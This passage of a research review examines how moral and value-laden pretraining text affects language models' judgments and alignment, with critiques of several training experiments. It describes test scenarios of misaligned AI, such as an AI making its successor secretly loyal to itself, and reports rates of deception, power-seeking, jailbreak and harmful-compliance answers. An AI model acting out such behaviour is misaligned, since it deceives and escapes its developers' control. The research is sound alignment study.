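The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, and kept 227 pairs after five annotators had checked them. In one moral pair, the first phrase describes comforting a crying child and the second describes mocking the child. A second group involves prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the use of evidence. An etiquette pair, for example, contrasts greeting the host at a party with avoiding the host. A third group describes things without judging anyone, such as a good or bad harvest. The researchers gave the models each phrase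 with and without "morally" at the end, and checked whether the models' next words expressed approval.

In each model, the researchers had already identified ten attention heads (components that carry information between words) that strongly affected its moral answers. On the new pairs, these heads mattered about as much for other norms as for moral ones. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other norms, was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads' output reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

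Liga and colleagues also examined features, patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal state. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". A phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as a moral phrase did. When the word was absent, they barely activated, even on moral phrases. The features come from seven of the models and capture little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so this method may have missed better moral features.

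The models could still tell the kinds of norm apart. When asked which kind a phrase involved, they chose the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But this information had little effect on their verdicts. Removing it weakened the preference for the better moral option by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

The cue-word features resemble a dictionary that flags "fairly universal protocol" as moral, so finding a supposedly moral feature in a model doesn't validate a count of moral words in its training data. The shared heads raise the possibility that a model learns to judge conduct partly from text about manners, safety and good workmanship. If so, it would be better to count all norm-laden text, because a count of moral content alone would miss relevant text. Shared heads don't establish this, though, because a model could learn from separate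 kinds of text and still process them in the same way. The heads also responded to good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, so they may handle many kinds of evaluation.

### Moral judgments without human labels

If pretraining text teaches moral judgment, a base model should be able to produce good verdicts without further moral training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this in four base models with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization.

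The method starts by randomly labeling a few claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", as true or false. It then adds and revises labels, searching for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. The researchers use human judgments only to check the result.

On 2,024 examples from the Norm Bank, a large collection of crowd workers' moral judgments, the labels were at least 81% accurate for all four models. They were more accurate than those from the chat versions of the same models, which had been through further training. On everyday moral cases from ETHICS, the method raised accuracy over ordinary prompting from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B. It helped less with utilitarian comparisons, where Llama-3.1-8B improved from 52% to 60%.

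This is the most direct evidence here that base models can already make many of the judgments people make, although ordinary prompting brings out only some of that ability. However, both benchmarks were public before the newer models appeared, and some of the longer ETHICS cases come from r/AmItheAsshole, so the models may have seen some of the cases during pretraining, possibly with their verdicts.

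Alizadeh and colleagues also note that the method seems to work only when a concept is already salient to the model. Everyday morality appears to be salient to these four models, but nobody has measured how much moral text a corpus must contain to make it so.

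## Training experiments that change how much value-laden text a model sees

To find out whether the amount of moral text in a corpus matters, researchers have to train models on different amounts and compare them. Suppose that 5% of a corpus is moral text and that a model trained on that corpus gives sensible moral verdicts. The model may have learned to do this from the moral text, a tenth as much may have been enough, or the verdicts may come mostly from later training. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by counting the moral text or by matching the model's wording to its training documents.

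For a fair comparison, the models should differ in little besides how much value-laden text they see. Researchers who delete pages have to replace them, or the second model will also have learned from less text. The models need the same design, later training and test, and any added text shouldn't give away the test's answers. Ideally, researchers would also train each version several times, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

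No published experiment seems to have varied the amount of ordinary moral text that a model sees. The closest ones changed text about AI systems, harmful content or animal welfare.

### Text about AI behaving well or badly

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a corpus's descriptions of AI affect how a model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. One version used the text unchanged. For another, they removed the 9.30% of pretraining data that a blocklist flagged as related to AI and repeated other documents in its place. Two more versions used the original text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and well in the other.

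The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

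| Training data | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents shows that the model had learned more than a list of answers. But it didn't have to generalize very far, because a single language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar subjects, such as deception and seeking power. OpenAI found that the effects of training on documents about aligned AI did not carry over to realistic tests, which is another reason for caution.

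The effect of removing text is less certain. Random guessing would give 50% misaligned answers, so a rate of 45% doesn't indicate a strong leaning toward misbehavior. The model trained on the original text was also the most swayed by the order of the answers. Some of the drop from 45% to 31% may therefore come from the filtered model answering more consistently, and some could be chance, since each version was trained only once.

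The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which included safety examples. When they prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate on questions with matching documents was 34% for models trained on the original text, 28% for those trained on the filtered text and 9% for those trained on text with added documents about well-behaved AI. Post-training narrowed some of the gaps, but the models trained with the added documents still did better.

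Oddly, the model trained throughout on extra documents about badly behaved AI now gave misaligned answers only 21% of the time, less often than the model trained on the original text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to remove. When they added such documents only near the end of training, the rate stayed above 40%. The same kind of text could therefore reduce or increase misalignment, depending on when the model saw it.

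Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining did not protect models from all harmful training later. When the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a small, specialized dataset) on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, whatever their pretraining data.

### A small share can outweigh a large one

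Removing 9.3% of the text lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 14 percentage points, or about 1.5 points for each percent removed. Adding about 1% lowered the rate by 36 points.

The comparison is crude, partly because the 9.3% is an inflated count. Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist to miss as little as possible, requiring it to catch all 230 documents in a labeled set that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. It flags any document that contains a term such as "transformer", or that mentions a robot and contains a word like "dangerous". A page about electrical transformers would presumably count as AI-related, as would a novel with a robot in one chapter and a dangerous dog in another.

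Even a perfect count would have grouped very different kinds of text. The natural documents included technical articles, news and science fiction. The synthetic ones focused on an AI facing a choice, what it did and why it rejected the alternative. A small amount of text about the relevant situation can evidently have a larger effect than much more text on the same general subject.

Timing also had a large effect. In another version, the researchers added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI in a final one-billion-token stage after mid-training. This was less than 0.1% of all the text the model saw, but its rate of misaligned answers before post-training fell to 0.9%, compared with 9% when ten times as much synthetic text was spread over all of training. The difference largely disappeared after post-training.

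Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include kindly AI characters, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These did much worse than the targeted documents. Possible reasons are that the targeted documents resembled the test and that most of the text in a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters.

This result suggests that a model of this size has trouble applying conduct shown in a story to a very different situation, though a larger model might manage it. A fairer test of the argument that models can pick up norms from stories that never state them would compare stories and articles about the same dilemmas.

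### Removing harmful text, or explaining it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed text about harmful human conduct. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to explain the context and the dangers. One page selling a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a bad request, and then into educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

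The test measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. After ordinary safety training, every model almost always refused. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to make them refuse less often, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
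| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Moral education brought the smallest of the three gains by Maini and colleagues' own figures, although they say it brought the largest. The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, the refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1. The order could have affected these results, since the moral education articles came last, when there was less left to improve, and covered the same material as the refusals. Each step also added a new kind of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more value-laden text from that of more varied text.

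Maini and colleagues found that training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse. They think that a model with no exposure to harmful patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Removing text helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but the two teams removed different kinds of text and measured different behavior. Neither result supports judging a corpus simply by how little bad conduct it describes.

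*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tests quantity more directly. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Each model trained only on safe text until these were introduced.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started seeing the safety text 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest before post-training, and the model that never saw it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. The quantity of safety text alone does not explain these results, because a model that starts at the beginning sees more than twice as much of it as one that starts at 60%.

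Starting earliest did work best with another way of generating text. The researchers had placed a warning tag in harmful passages during pretraining, and the software dropped any continuation that seemed likely to lead to the tag. Longer training probably taught the model to associate the tag with harmful content more reliably. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters beyond total quantity, though their design changed both at once.

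### Comments in the assistant's own voice

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, separated timing from quantity more cleanly. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had a language model annotate about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus with comments that applied these principles. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. The comments were in the first person and followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies in conversation. They averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

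One model of three billion parameters saw the comments throughout pretraining, while another saw them only in a final stage. Both were trained to predict the same tokens overall and then had the same post-training, so only the timing of the comments differed.

In moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late version and 18 points less often than a model that saw no comments. It also scored higher on a test of the constitution, beating the late version by 14 points on the harder questions. When the researchers ranked 16 values by the models' choices in the dilemmas, truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the models with early comments, while learning and creativity ranked highest for all the others. But late comments were enough to help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get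 around their refusals.

This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that, before post-training, text added late changed their models most. However, Tice and colleagues gave the late models a tenth as much synthetic text, so they varied quantity as well as timing. After post-training, their best results came from text present throughout, though the advantage over the latest insertion was small. The teams also used different kinds of text and tests. There is no good evidence yet for a general rule about whether moral text has more effect early or late in training.

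Who made the comment also mattered. In smaller models, third-person comments or plain summaries of the document left scores on the constitution test close to those of a model with no comments. The summaries served as a control, showing that adding text alone wasn't enough to change the scores. These experiments can't show what drove the results on moral dilemmas, because all the methods performed about equally on the dilemmas at that model size.

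The benefit of early comments also depended on post-training. The researchers had rewritten the example conversations for post-training so that the assistant reflected on its values in the same style as in the comments. When they used the original conversations, the early version largely lost its advantage in the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues think post-training has to connect the assistant to a character the model has already learned. If so, the same amount of moral text in pretraining could affect two models very differently, depending on their post-training.

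Another experiment gave more direct evidence that the pretraining text had an effect. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early version still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did. The early version could only have learned of these articles in pretraining, although citing a principle is much easier than acting on it.

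### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

Activists have a practical interest in these questions because they can write text that developers will later collect. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. The researchers disclose that they work with animal welfare organizations, and Gnauck belongs to the group that made the edits.

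In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model on passages from the edits and an equal number of random Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits in each of five runs. For general questions about the same companies and politicians, four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would give.

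One would expect passages about animal welfare to help a model predict text on that subject more than random passages do. A more demanding test compared edited sections of Wikipedia articles with other sections of the same articles. Edited sections made up 68% of the top five results for animal welfare questions and 52% for general ones, where chance is 50%.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal welfare text, it was 32% lower for a model trained on the edits (8.4) than for one trained on the random passages (12.4). Their account of the method suggests that they tested the models on the same passages they had used for training, although they call this text held out. Even on held-out text, a model can become better at predicting sentences about battery cages without becoming more likely to oppose the cages. Brazilek and colleagues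 acknowledge that they did not measure what a chatbot would say.

They nevertheless argue that the edits have already shaped the largest models, with an effect only two to five times weaker than in their experiment. They base that estimate on the relative sizes of the models' pretraining corpora, but they measured the effects by fine-tuning on 236 passages, half of which were edits. The edits would be a tiny share of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so the effect could be far weaker than they estimate.

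### Asserting a view or describing a scene

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tried to measure a model's stance directly. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 for each of ten stylistic features. The passages in each pair covered the same scene but differed in one feature. In one pair, about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, one passage calls rescuing it a moral duty, while the other refers to a protocol and the risk of contamination.

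For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another copy on the 100 that didn't. They tested both copies on 50 questions, each with two possible answers. Both answers mentioned animal welfare in nearly the same vocabulary, but only one favored it. The score was the average log probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer. The table shows the score of the copy trained on passages with the feature minus the score of the copy trained on passages without it, averaged over five runs.

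| Feature of the training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluation, such as praise | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Happening now, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
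| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

For moral vocabulary in the smaller model, +0.174 means the probability of the pro-welfare answer relative to the other answer was about 19% higher per token (e^0.174 ≈ 1.19). Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only about the scene when the text describes one.

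The evidence for this is suggestive but has several weaknesses. Both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's score, so several features counted as "positive" only because passages with them lowered the score less than passages without them. Fine-tuning on a hundred short passages also differs greatly from pretraining on trillions of tokens.

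The wording of the answers may also have affected the results. Brazilek and Dunn mention that the pro-welfare answers were somewhat more direct and the others made more concessions. Training on hedged passages might make a model favor answers with concessions simply because they sound like those passages. This could explain much of the effect of hedging and certainty, especially since the passages about certainty mostly state facts, such as whether sensors have confirmed that an animal is in the shaft. It is a less convincing explanation for the effects of moral vocabulary and severe harm, which were significant in both models.

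The first person had no effect in the animal passages, where "I" is a crew member at work. This doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues' results, because the "I" in their comments is the assistant the model will later play. The connection to that role may matter more than the pronoun.

The two animal-welfare studies looked at different kinds of concrete detail, and only the second measured the model's stance, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. In the first, the most influential Wikipedia edits tended to be about specific, dated commitments, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. In the second, sensory detail, such as the sound of claws on metal, weakened the model's stance. Text can be very useful for predicting what people write about a subject and still do little to change a model's judgment of it.

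### What to record besides quantity

These experiments suggest adding several labels to a count of moral text. Readers could mark whether each sampled passage asserts a norm, reports someone else's view or only describes conduct. "The landlord kept the deposit" and "The landlord had no right to keep the deposit" may concern the same event, but they could affect a model differently. Labeling descriptions would also let researchers test whether models learn much from unstated norms.

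Readers could also record who acts and who judges. Nearly all moral text on the web is presumably about people. Researchers don't know how much this text affects a model's conduct as an assistant, compared with the much smaller amount about AI. Passages in which one person asks for help and another refuses on moral grounds might be a useful separate category, since they resemble an assistant's situation.

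The stage of training is easier to record, but usually only for the developer. A count should separate moral passages in the mid-training data from those in the main crawl. Outsiders can rarely do this because, as Islam and Zaman found, few releases include an adequate breakdown of the training text.

Nobody knows yet how to weight these labels, so it is too early to combine them into a single score. Researchers could start to estimate the weights by training otherwise identical models on corpora with, for example, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of ordinary moral argument, such as advice threads, and testing them on dilemmas from another source. If the models' judgments stopped improving after 0.1%, it would make little practical difference whether researchers counted 2% or 3% in a corpus.
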